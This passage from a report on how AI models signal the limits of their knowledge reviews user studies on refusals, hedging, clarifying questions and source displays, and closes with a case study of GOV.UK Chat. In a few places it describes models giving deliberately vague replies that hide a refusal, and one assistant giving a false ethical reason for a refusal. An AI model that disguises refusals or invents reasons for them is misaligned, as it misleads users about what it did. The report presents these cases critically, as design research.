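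This result is a weak argument for guessing, because the participants had nothing to lose from a false answer. The refusals also didn't measurably damage the system's reputation. Overall ratings, which included trust and willingness to use the system again, were about the same in all five groups. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the system that never declined. They were also worse at telling its true answers from its false ones, so operators should be especially reluctant to give them more guesses.

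Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people believe an assistant's answers more when it sometimes declines to answer. People rated the answers as equally accurate whether or not the system had declined other questions.

The experiment gave people no alternative, so it can't show whether they would have given up or searched elsewhere. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) provides some evidence from interviews about using chatbots for mental health support. Some users later accepted a refusal, others abandoned the chatbot, and one moved to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. Users and clinicians both wanted the chatbot to connect people with outside help, and one suggestion was that it should later ask whom they had called.

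When a company's policy keeps a chatbot from answering, the user can reasonably try another chatbot, since another company may have a different policy. Switching is a poor response to missing evidence, because the second chatbot may have the same gap and answer anyway. A useful referral therefore names a place that can answer the particular question, instead of just saying "Please consult a professional."

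### Answering in part

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as one for classic jokes. People liked full answers best. Among replies that held something back, they preferred "partial compliance", which lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers define a partially compliant reply as one that is deliberately vague or incomplete and never says that it is refusing. They describe the effect as "an illusion of compliance". The experiment can't show whether people liked the general information or liked not being told no. The nearest honest equivalent, a reply that openly declined and offered related information, was rated between the flat refusal and the vague answer.

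Vagueness may be justified when the subject is dangerous, but when the assistant simply lacks a page on the subject, a vague reply hides the gap again. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is stricter. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude may withhold its reasons, but it must say that it isn't helping.

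A partial answer should state what it leaves out, preferably near the top, unlike the Meta AI reply that put its caution in the sixth paragraph.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on stated doubt in which 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight answers were right. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could use any other sources.

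| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure" on half its answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear" on half its answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

In the experiment, the personal hedge ("I'm not sure") cut agreement and raised accuracy by about nine points, but it also made people less keen to use the system. The impersonal hedge ("It's not clear") changed agreement and accuracy in the same directions, but those changes could be due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that the personal hedge works and the impersonal one doesn't, though people often read it that way.

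The hedges also appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they gave no indication of which answers to doubt. Accuracy still rose, partly because people checked the answers. In the "I'm not sure" group, they reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But the same group answered 73.6% of questions correctly when the AI's answer had no hedge and 75.7% when it had one, both well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from a general wariness that extended to unhedged answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had only about a hundred people and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

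Even the warned groups did worse than people without AI on the questions the system got wrong. A hedge reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. The system was also wrong far more often than most current assistants would be, so disagreeing with it was unusually likely to be correct.

Later work by Steyvers and colleagues, using other models and questions, supports the finding that people rely less on an answer that opens with doubt. A hedge might plausibly also lead people to open the cited source, but the pilot study in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) is too weak to establish this. It reports that people opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones, but it had six participants and its figures are hard to reconcile. Across all trials, they imply that people who never opened the source accepted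 nearly every answer with an irrelevant citation and only about 62% of those with a relevant one.

### Asking a question first

An assistant can't answer "Do I get a council tax discount?" until it knows whether the person lives alone. It should obviously ask, and OpenAI (2025) tells its models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, particularly before actions that depend on guesses about what the user wants.

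There is a side effect, however. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, with three fixed requirements per decision. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. One of its three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In the lock example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, follow that preference, and recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

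| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people more likely to accept recommendations, by about as much for sound ones as for faulty ones. People didn't become noticeably worse at telling the two apart.

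People who had answered questions also accepted a faulty recommendation more often when the fault was in a part they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the question and answer make that part of the task feel settled. Alternatively, a paragraph that follows the person's own choice may simply look right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used invented decisions in which two out of three recommendations were faulty, so real users may be more careful.

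An assistant can still ask questions, but it should check its sources first and, once the person replies, say what the answer has and hasn't settled. The council's assistant might reply that people who live alone can usually get a discount and that it hasn't checked the resident's own account.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

A reply such as "I can't help with that" could mean that a page is missing, a tool is missing or the subject is forbidden. The person has to guess which, and a wrong guess wastes their time.

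Someone who mistakes a gap in the assistant's information for a rule against answering may give up on the subject, but the opposite mistake can be worse. If a pharmacy's assistant isn't allowed to diagnose but answers a request for a diagnosis with "I don't have enough information", the person may reasonably describe the rash again, add a photograph and wait. No amount of detail would change the answer, and they could have been calling a doctor in that time.

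Users can misread even a plain hedge. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the system expressed doubt. A majority (102) thought it had been unable to answer that particular question, the interpretation an operator would want. But a few thought it was protecting itself from blame, trying to seem more human, or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who takes "I'm not sure" for legal caution has little reason to check the answer.

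*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into those where the assistant cannot answer and those where it should not. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the second kind into policy and ethics. They draw on older work about how people refuse each other. Citing an inability puts the responsibility on the speaker, citing a rule puts it on whoever made the rule, and citing a moral objection puts it on the person who asked. When they sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, 70% of the refusals gave a moral reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited an inability.

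Calling a request "inappropriate" may often be right when the request is harmful, but it would be a bad habit to carry over to a council's website. A resident who asks whether their parking appeal will succeed has done nothing wrong, and calling the prediction "inappropriate" implies that they have. "I'm not permitted to predict appeals" correctly attributes the limit to the council. Li and colleagues studied only the models' wording, so we don't yet know how much the difference matters to users.

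A person told "I have no source after March" knows to look for something newer, one told "I cannot open that page" knows to paste in the text, and one told "I am not permitted to advise on this" knows to ask someone else. In the grading instructions for their search tests, Xie and colleagues likewise describe the ideal abstention as one that points to the source of the uncertainty.

The reason given for a missing answer has to be true, and a model that supplies its own reason may produce a false one. In WildChat, for example, an assistant called a task unethical when it only lacked internet access. It is safer for the software to pass on the reason from whichever check stopped the answer. The software already has this information, whether the cause was an empty search, a low confidence score or a scope filter.

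### One poor reply, rewritten

Suppose the council's assistant gives the same reply to three residents: "I'm sorry, I'm unable to provide that information. Please contact the relevant department." The first asked what a replacement allotment key costs, the second when the recycling centre closes on a bank holiday, and the third whether their parking appeal will succeed.

| What stopped the answer | A better reply |
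|---|---|
| Missing source | "I searched the council's website and didn't find a price for replacement allotment keys. The closest page is about renting a plot, and it doesn't mention keys. The allotments team can tell you, and their number is on that page." |
| Low-confidence fact | "It probably closes at 4 p.m., but I'm not sure. The only bank holiday hours I found are from last year. Ring the centre before you load the car." |
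| Excluded topic | "I'm not permitted to predict whether an appeal will succeed. I can explain the grounds for appealing and how to send one in. For an opinion on your own case, try an independent advice service." |

In the first reply, the assistant says only that the search found nothing. In the second, it gives the answer first because the answer is probably right and the person can check it by phone. If a mistake would harm the person more than a wasted trip would, as with a deadline for an eviction hearing, the assistant should leave out the guess and give only the phone number.

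The third reply offers the closest thing the assistant can do, in case the scope filter has misclassified the question. It doesn't apologise or explain the policy at length.

All three wordings are longer than the original, which may annoy someone reading on a phone, but each is still only three or four sentences. Evidence from Nahar and colleagues suggests that giving a reason helps when refusals are rare. Nobody has tested these particular wordings, though, so an operator should try them on a few dozen real users before adopting them.

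### When every answer carries a warning

Adding "I may be wrong" to every answer is the easiest way to be cautious, but it is useless. Although the warning is true each time, it doesn't help users tell doubtful answers from sound ones.

In the earlier example of the council's 1,000 questions, the answers fell into three bands that were 95%, 70% and 30% right. Suppose the assistant answers every question and hedges according to its confidence.

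| Which answers get a hedge | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 21% | – |
| The two less confident bands | 45% | 5% |
| The least confident band only | 70% | 12% |

If the assistant hedges every answer, the resident can infer only that about one in five is wrong, not which ones. Hedging only the two lower confidence bands separates answers that are wrong nearly half the time from those that are wrong one time in twenty. It would be better still to use "probably" for the middle band and "I'm not sure, please check" for the lowest. Software can choose the phrase from the confidence score, so that each phrase always means the same thing.

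The best argument that a general warning may do some good comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment, where hedges placed at random still made people more accurate. But those people answered eight questions in one sitting, and half of the answers they saw had no hedge. Someone who has seen the same phrase many times will probably skip it, as people do with the standing disclaimer under a chat window. That is a guess, because the experiment was too short to test it.

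Blanket hedging can also be a way to avoid commitment, which *Claude's Constitution* treats as a form of dishonesty. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* repeats the constitution's rule against "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" given to avoid controversy or placate people.

Without instructions about hedging, models tend to hedge too little. The studies that *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews found that models hedge little and choose their hedging words inconsistently. In one of them, from 2023, models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Another found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people most need to know how far to trust the answer. Telling a model to "be cautious" won't fix this, since it can easily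 make the model hedge too much. To check whether hedges are informative, an operator can split a few hundred answers into hedged and unhedged and compare the error rates. If the rates are about the same, the hedges don't help users judge which answers to trust.

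## Showing coverage on the screen

A hedge can appear only after someone has asked a question, but the screen around the chat can show a limit earlier and keep it in view for longer. The council might put a scope statement above the text box, a warning below it and a list of sources beside each answer.

### Before the first question

Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction begin with the recommendation that designers make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. The council's assistant could tell users, "I answer questions from the council's website. I can't see your account or predict appeals." To say how well it answers, the operator needs to test it first, and could then add a result such as "In our March test, nine in ten answers about fees were right."

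Many assistants also show example prompts, which are questions the user can click. They are quicker to read than a statement, but they show only requests that work. A resident who sees "How do I appeal against a parking fine?" may well expect the assistant to judge the appeal too. The council could put an excluded request next to each example, using the pairs from its written scope.

A longer list covers more limits, but the resident has to remember it and work out which item applies. Some assistants, including GOV.UK Chat, show this kind of information on opening screens. Another option is to show it only when it is relevant.

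A voice assistant has no screen for a list of its abilities, so it has little choice but to explain them aloud. Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Conversational Agents*, built two versions of a spoken recipe assistant. After a misunderstanding, the ordinary version asked the person to repeat the request. The other version said what it had understood and what kind of request would fit at that point. It could also detect a person's inefficient habits, such as adding ingredients one at a time when the assistant could take several at once.

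Each of the 52 people in the analysis had three conversations with one of the two versions. Those who heard the explanations spoke at significantly greater length, but their idea of what the assistant could do wasn't significantly more accurate. Both groups' knowledge improved over the three conversations. Practice therefore seems to have taught people about as much as the explanations did, although a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

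People probably learn less about an assistant's limits through practice when the assistant is fluent. They could tell when the recipe assistant hadn't understood them, so they could learn from its failures. When an assistant confidently gives a resident an invented price for an allotment key, the resident learns nothing about the limit, at least until the bill arrives.

### The warning under the text box

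Many chat assistants keep a warning on the screen that AI can make mistakes. The warning is easy to add, but it helps only if it changes what people do with good and bad answers.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a warning of this kind with 400 people in the United States. Participants answered logic questions from the law school admission test and counted chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. They answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's advice always ended with the same reminder to verify it. Another group saw the model's least certain words highlighted, and another got the reasoning without the final answer.

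The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show how often people would make the right choice, which is to follow good advice or resist bad advice.

| What people saw | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice | Right choices if half the advice is good | Right choices if 90% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
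| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and removing the answer both helped people resist bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. If they did, both methods would do more harm than good in an assistant that is right nine times in ten. On the logic questions, the drop could be due to chance. The drop was clearer with the jars, where removing the final estimate cut the share of helpful advice that had any influence on people's guesses from 91% to 67%.

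On the logic questions, only the plain reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. People who saw it also gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice. But the reminder brought no such improvement with the jars, and the logic result was barely statistically significant in a study that made many comparisons.

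Each person also saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may stop noticing a fixed warning. A hedge on every answer has the same problem. The researchers suggest showing the warning only where errors are common, which for the council might mean on questions about deadlines.

### Marking the doubtful parts

One reply can contain a well-known fact and a shaky one, so it seems sensible to mark them separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested such marking in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people in the United States, most of them graduates. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, whose answers were wrong half the time. They could also follow the links in its answers or search the web.

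A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Another quarter saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The rest saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had given them.

| Uncertainty display | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
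|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of claims | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, but there was no sign that the increase came mainly when the AI was right. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words had been checked. The shading reflected only how predictable each word was, which is a poor guide to whether a statement is true.

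The diagram didn't change agreement, but it made people check less. People who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no display, and they followed fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. Less checking would be bad for the charity that advises on school lunches, because its users need to find out that another country has a different rule.

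The experiment may understate how much uncertainty displays can help people. The researchers wanted to test what current products could show, so they did not correct the model's scores, although such scores are often overconfident. The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the software calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in their results.

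Even an accurate mark leaves the reader to work out what is doubtful and how to check it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a display designed to help with both. It can mark a word, a sentence, a longer passage or a clash between two statements. It lists the marks in order of priority, and clicking on one opens a card that explains why the text is suspect and suggests a way to check it.

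Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each checked two long AI answers, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They worked as if preparing notes for a teammate and could check only five items in each answer.

With U-Lens, the task took an average of 22 minutes instead of 29. People wasted an average of 0.1 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.8 with the simpler display. They chose the software's main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they weren't just obeying it. But their final judgements were not significantly more accurate. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study.

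Several people worried about what U-Lens hadn't marked. One said there was "no way" they would check an error in an unmarked sentence. Six raised concerns about fragmented reading or a weaker grasp of the whole answer. A small number of wasted checks doesn't show how many errors remained in the unmarked text. If the software misses an error, the missing mark may reassure the reader and hide the gap again.

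### Sources beside the answer

A source panel lets people check an answer against something outside the model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether that helps. In the experiment, 308 people in the United States each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional assistant, Theta, which was right on half of them. Some of Theta's replies gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links or both.

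| Theta's reply | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations drew people towards Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation helped in both cases. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit.

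The better layout depends on how often the assistant is right. Theta was right half the time, and at that rate showing the sources alone led to the most correct answers. By the figures in the table, sources with an explanation do better once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. Most working assistants should be well above that, so this experiment isn't a good reason for the council to remove explanations. The council could still put the sources above the explanation, as Kim and colleagues suggest, since people seemed slightly less likely to open a source when they had an explanation.

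Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and even they usually answered incorrectly.

The links in the experiment were also better than real ones often are. They all worked and were relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate, whereas Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages often failed to support the specific claim. A panel of weak sources could do harm, because links make an answer look credible even to people who don't open them. When Theta was wrong, adding links to a bare answer raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

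An empty panel can be informative too. Twenty-nine people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and one called the missing links "a red flag". In the experiment this was a poor clue, because the researchers had removed the links at random. It could be a good clue on the council's website if the panel were empty whenever the search found no suitable page. The resident asking about the allotment key could then tell that the search had found nothing suitable, much as a reader can from a blank in an index.

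Ordinary retrieval would fill the panel with pages about renting a plot, even if none of them gave the price. To leave the panel empty in such cases, the software has to first check whether each passage contains enough to answer the question, and show only the passages that do. Related pages could go under a separate heading, such as "Related, but doesn't give the price".

A wrong answer sometimes contradicts itself, which can warn the reader. Theta, for example, wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, though, so some of the difference may come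 from the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights such contradictions, but it would not flag a wrong answer that is consistent throughout.

### People who check and people who don't

Whether people click on a source may depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong for half of the questions. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened, and a button beside the chat opened a web search.

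People tended either to open at least one ordinary web page on every question (82 people) or to open none at all (63). Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no measurable difference to whether they checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected it.

People were slightly more likely to open an ordinary web page when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot. A display that marks such questions might therefore prompt some extra checking, but the experiment didn't test one.

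Checking didn't reliably lead to the right answer either. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but people who opened more ordinary web pages were not. The study used questions on which web sources conflict, so searching may work better for simpler facts. When the chatbot was wrong, people also agreed with it more often if it used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!"

A panel that people have to open will do little to help the 63 who never looked. The charity could instead print each source's title, date and area next to the answer. The mother in Glasgow would then see "School lunches in England" without clicking on anything.

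### Scope beside the answer

That label shows the limit of one source. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested how well people recognise such limits in charts that explain how an AI model decides how much credit to give card applicants. One chart shows how much each factor, such as an applicant's payment record, raised or lowered their score, but not whether the score would rise if that factor increased. Another uses curves to show how the score would change as each factor varied, but not which factor mattered most to the current score. In interviews, all nine participants inferred the most important factor from the curves anyway.

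In the main experiment, 316 people each studied one kind of chart. A third had only the chart and a short note on what it shows. The others could also question a chatbot. When someone asked for something the chart couldn't show, the chatbot explained why. For half of the chatbot users, it then supplied a second chart that contained the answer.

Everyone then answered, without the chatbot, ten questions about new applicants. The chart supported an answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

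| Help during practice | Unsupported questions recognised: factor chart | Unsupported questions recognised: curves | Supported questions answered correctly: factor chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% | 67.6% |
| Scope explained | 49.7% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Scope explained and second chart given | 65.7% | 60.6% | 80.4% |

Explaining the scope to people who had the factor chart raised the share of unsupported questions they recognized by 21 percentage points, but they still missed about half. Adding the second chart raised that share by another 16 points. People also got more of the supported questions right, so they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

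The group with only a note had read what the chart shows but still missed most of what was left out. This suggests that an opening screen listing only the subjects an assistant covers may not help users recognize what it doesn't cover.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second chart helped because the contrast made the first chart's limits clearer. But the chatbot groups also spent six or seven minutes asking questions, and this extra practice, which the note-only group didn't get, may account for some of their gain. No group in the main experiment received a second chart without an explanation of scope, so the results don't separate the effect of the chart from that of the explanation.

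The gain may not carry over to an ordinary chat assistant. The researchers could write down in advance what each chart can't show, and their software compared each question with that description. An assistant's coverage can change from one question to the next, so the software would first have to find the gap, and would sometimes get it wrong. The researchers also had another chart with the missing information, whereas the council may have no page on allotment keys to offer. And the test offered people a "cannot tell" option on every question, which was usually the right answer, but a resident reading a fluent answer isn't prompted to consider that option.

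The design still suits cases where the operator knows where the assistant's coverage ends and what lies beyond it. The charity can put "This rule covers England" beside its answer, with a link to the Scottish government's page.

### Showing the whole collection

A contents list lets a reader notice a gap before asking anything, and an assistant with a fixed collection of documents could have one too. The council's software could build a topic list from its web pages, showing the number of pages and the latest update for each topic. A resident who opened "Allotments" and found only one page, called "Renting a plot", would have reason to doubt that the assistant could give the price of a key. A map could show coverage by place, so the charity's map would have England shaded and Scotland blank. The assistant could also let people browse the documents.

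These views can mislead just as a thin encyclopedia article can, since 40 pages on council tax may all leave out the same exemption. A list that staff update by hand will also gradually stop matching the collection, so the software should generate it. None of this helps much with gaps in a general-purpose assistant's memory, because those gaps don't correspond to topics.

People may also misread a view that contains everything they need. Xuan and colleagues showed interviewees three charts on one screen, which together held the answer to every question about the applicant. Interviewees often kept using a favourite chart for questions it couldn't answer. One wrongly used the curves to rank the factors, then checked the chart that does rank them. Because the two seemed to agree, the interviewee took this as proof that the curves could rank the factors too.

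The mistakes nine people made when reading charts about credit are weak evidence about topic lists, but they suggest that a list should state what each part leaves out, as in "Allotments: renting a plot. No prices for keys or repairs."

The council could use the paired questions from its audit to test whether its topic list works. Residents would predict whether the assistant could answer each question, half of them after browsing the list and half after seeing only an empty text box. The test needs both questions in a pair, because seeing "Allotments" on the list could make people more confident that the assistant can answer the question about the rent and the one about the key.

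## GOV.UK Chat from pilot to public launch

The British government runs an assistant, GOV.UK Chat, that is much like the imaginary council's. It answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services, using only the guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, has published test results and design changes since January 2024, and outsiders have tested the assistant since its launch.

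### From a prototype to the public

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes how civil servants tried to break the system, a dozen users then tested it, and GDS then invited 1,000 people to use it. In a survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% found the replies useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts who checked a sample of answers found them not accurate enough for GOV.UK, and in a few cases the assistant had made something up. Some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

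Two larger pilots followed. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* describes the first, which GDS linked from business pages on the website.

| Stage | Where people found it | Users | Questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pilot, late 2024 | 30 GOV.UK pages for businesses | 10,136 | 23,838 | GPT-4o |
| App pilot, October 2025 | A test version of the GOV.UK app for iPhones | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
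| First weeks in the public app, from 26 March 2026 | The GOV.UK app | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 | Claude |

GDS added the assistant to the public app in March without announcing it, to watch how people used it. GDS officially launched the assistant on 14 May 2026, with *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026). In August GDS still called the assistant experimental and planned to start testing it on the website later in the year.

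### From question to answer

DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published a technical record of the version of GOV.UK Chat used in the app pilot. GOV.UK had more than 700,000 pages at the time. GDS excluded types of document that were likely to contain personal data or that it thought unsuitable for a chatbot, which left about 100,000 pages. Software split these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages.

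GOV.UK Chat first checks each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise, a language model classifies the request as, for example, a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that each kind gets its own type of response. If guidance can answer the question, the software retrieves passages, favouring more current and relevant types of page, and Claude uses them to write a reply with links. Another call to a language model checks the draft for advice, tone and quality, and the user sees the reply only if it passes.

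In the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate reply, and these safeguards stopped all of them. But replies took 10.7 seconds on average, and people were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster ones. They also liked seeing the first part of a reply before the rest was ready. GDS would have to redesign some of its safeguards to offer this, presumably because the last check needs a finished draft.

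### What the 90% and the 88% measure

The accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) by the Government Digital Service (GDS). Automated tools and subject experts, including staff from GDS and other departments, rated the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. A minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that GDS also used independent evaluation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

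GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better language models. It changed both the models and the search between versions, so the figures don't separate their effects. GDS also says its assistant scores higher on government questions than popular consumer assistants, but it gives no figures for those assistants. Readers can't check this claim against the CitizenQuery-UK results, because ODI researchers tested only general models and scored the answers differently.

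The second figure is the answer rate, which is now 88% for in-scope questions. GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, in which the assistant could ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. GDS had added this feature because some people in the web pilot received no answer when they phrased questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer with confidence.

Together, the two figures give a rough idea of what happens to 1,000 in-scope questions.

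| Result | Questions | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate and complete answer | 792 | Only by checking |
| An inaccurate or incomplete answer | 88 | Only by checking, unless the reply says what it leaves out |
| No answer | 120 | Yes |

So about 79% of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer, if the 90% accuracy rate applies only to the answers given, as the table assumes. GDS describes the 90% as a rating of answers but doesn't say how it treated questions that got none. If the 88% answer rate and the 90% accuracy rate describe the same questions, GDS can't have counted unanswered questions as failures, because accuracy could then be no higher than 88%. If it counted them all as accurate, there would be 100 faulty answers instead of 88.

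The 120 people without an answer know to try a search or a helpline, but most of the 88 probably don't know they need to. Some do get a warning, because GDS has the assistant give a partial answer that acknowledges the limit when guidance on a topic is thin. GDS hasn't said how often this happens.

User surveys can't replace these ratings, because people who can't see an error have no reason to mark an assistant down for it. In the app pilot's survey, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023, when experts had judged the answers too inaccurate. The later survey had only 45 responses, though, so a real change could easily have gone undetected.

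GDS has not published the answer rate from before it added clarifying questions, so their effect is unknown. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, which draws on 200 real questions put to a system that searched all of GOV.UK, gives some idea of what they were meant to fix. When someone asked for the State Pension age, the system replied that it didn't have that specific information and linked to a page for checking it, although GOV.UK publishes the ages. Kowalczyk's sketch of a better reply gives the age, 66 for most people, and offers help with planning for retirement. Kowalczyk also suggests asking clarifying questions before trying to answer, but notes that it is difficult to personalise replies without adding more steps for the user.

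### Getting people to notice the warning

The Government Digital Service had most trouble warning users that answers could be wrong. Its *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that neither a short text on the start page nor a separate page headed "before you start" worked well enough. Some people thought answers drawn from GOV.UK couldn't be wrong. Others thought that an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, or that they would spot any mistake themselves.

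For the web pilot, GDS therefore put the warning into the chat as a series of timed messages, so that people could read each one before the next appeared. People then chose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained that a language model can present false information confidently, and that this is true of all such tools. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that the assistant could be wrong, much higher than in earlier tests, although GDS had changed the wording of its question. About one in five still didn't understand, even though GDS had rewritten the warning several times.

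The app has less room. According to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), users now see three opening screens:

1. The purpose and scope of the assistant.
2. A reminder that AI can make mistakes, with encouragement to check answers against the sources.
3. How GDS uses data from conversations.

GDS also condensed the web version's three introductory messages into one. It believes the single message is just as clear, but the figure of almost 80% comes from the three-message version, so the shorter one would be worth testing too.

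Each answer also comes with links to the pages the assistant used. These began as a list that showed developers what the search had found. In testing, users followed the links for reassurance or to read more, so GDS turned the list into a feature called "check this answer". Users can compare an answer with its source only if they open the source, and most people in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta never opened one.

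The scope statement is less complete. GOV.UK's public guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), explains that the assistant uses only GOV.UK guidance and can make mistakes, but it doesn't list the requests the assistant will decline, the most important of which are requests for advice. The government's publicity makes that limit harder to guess. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers" and gave "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" as a suitable question. The answer to the second half depends on the person's circumstances, so general guidance can't settle it. Users also told GDS that the assistant felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot.

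### When the assistant won't answer

The consumer organisation Which? tested how the assistant responds to questions outside its coverage. If a user asks about something unrelated to government, such as who will win the World Cup, it says that it can't answer and invites another question. That reply is adequate because people with questions about football know where else to look.

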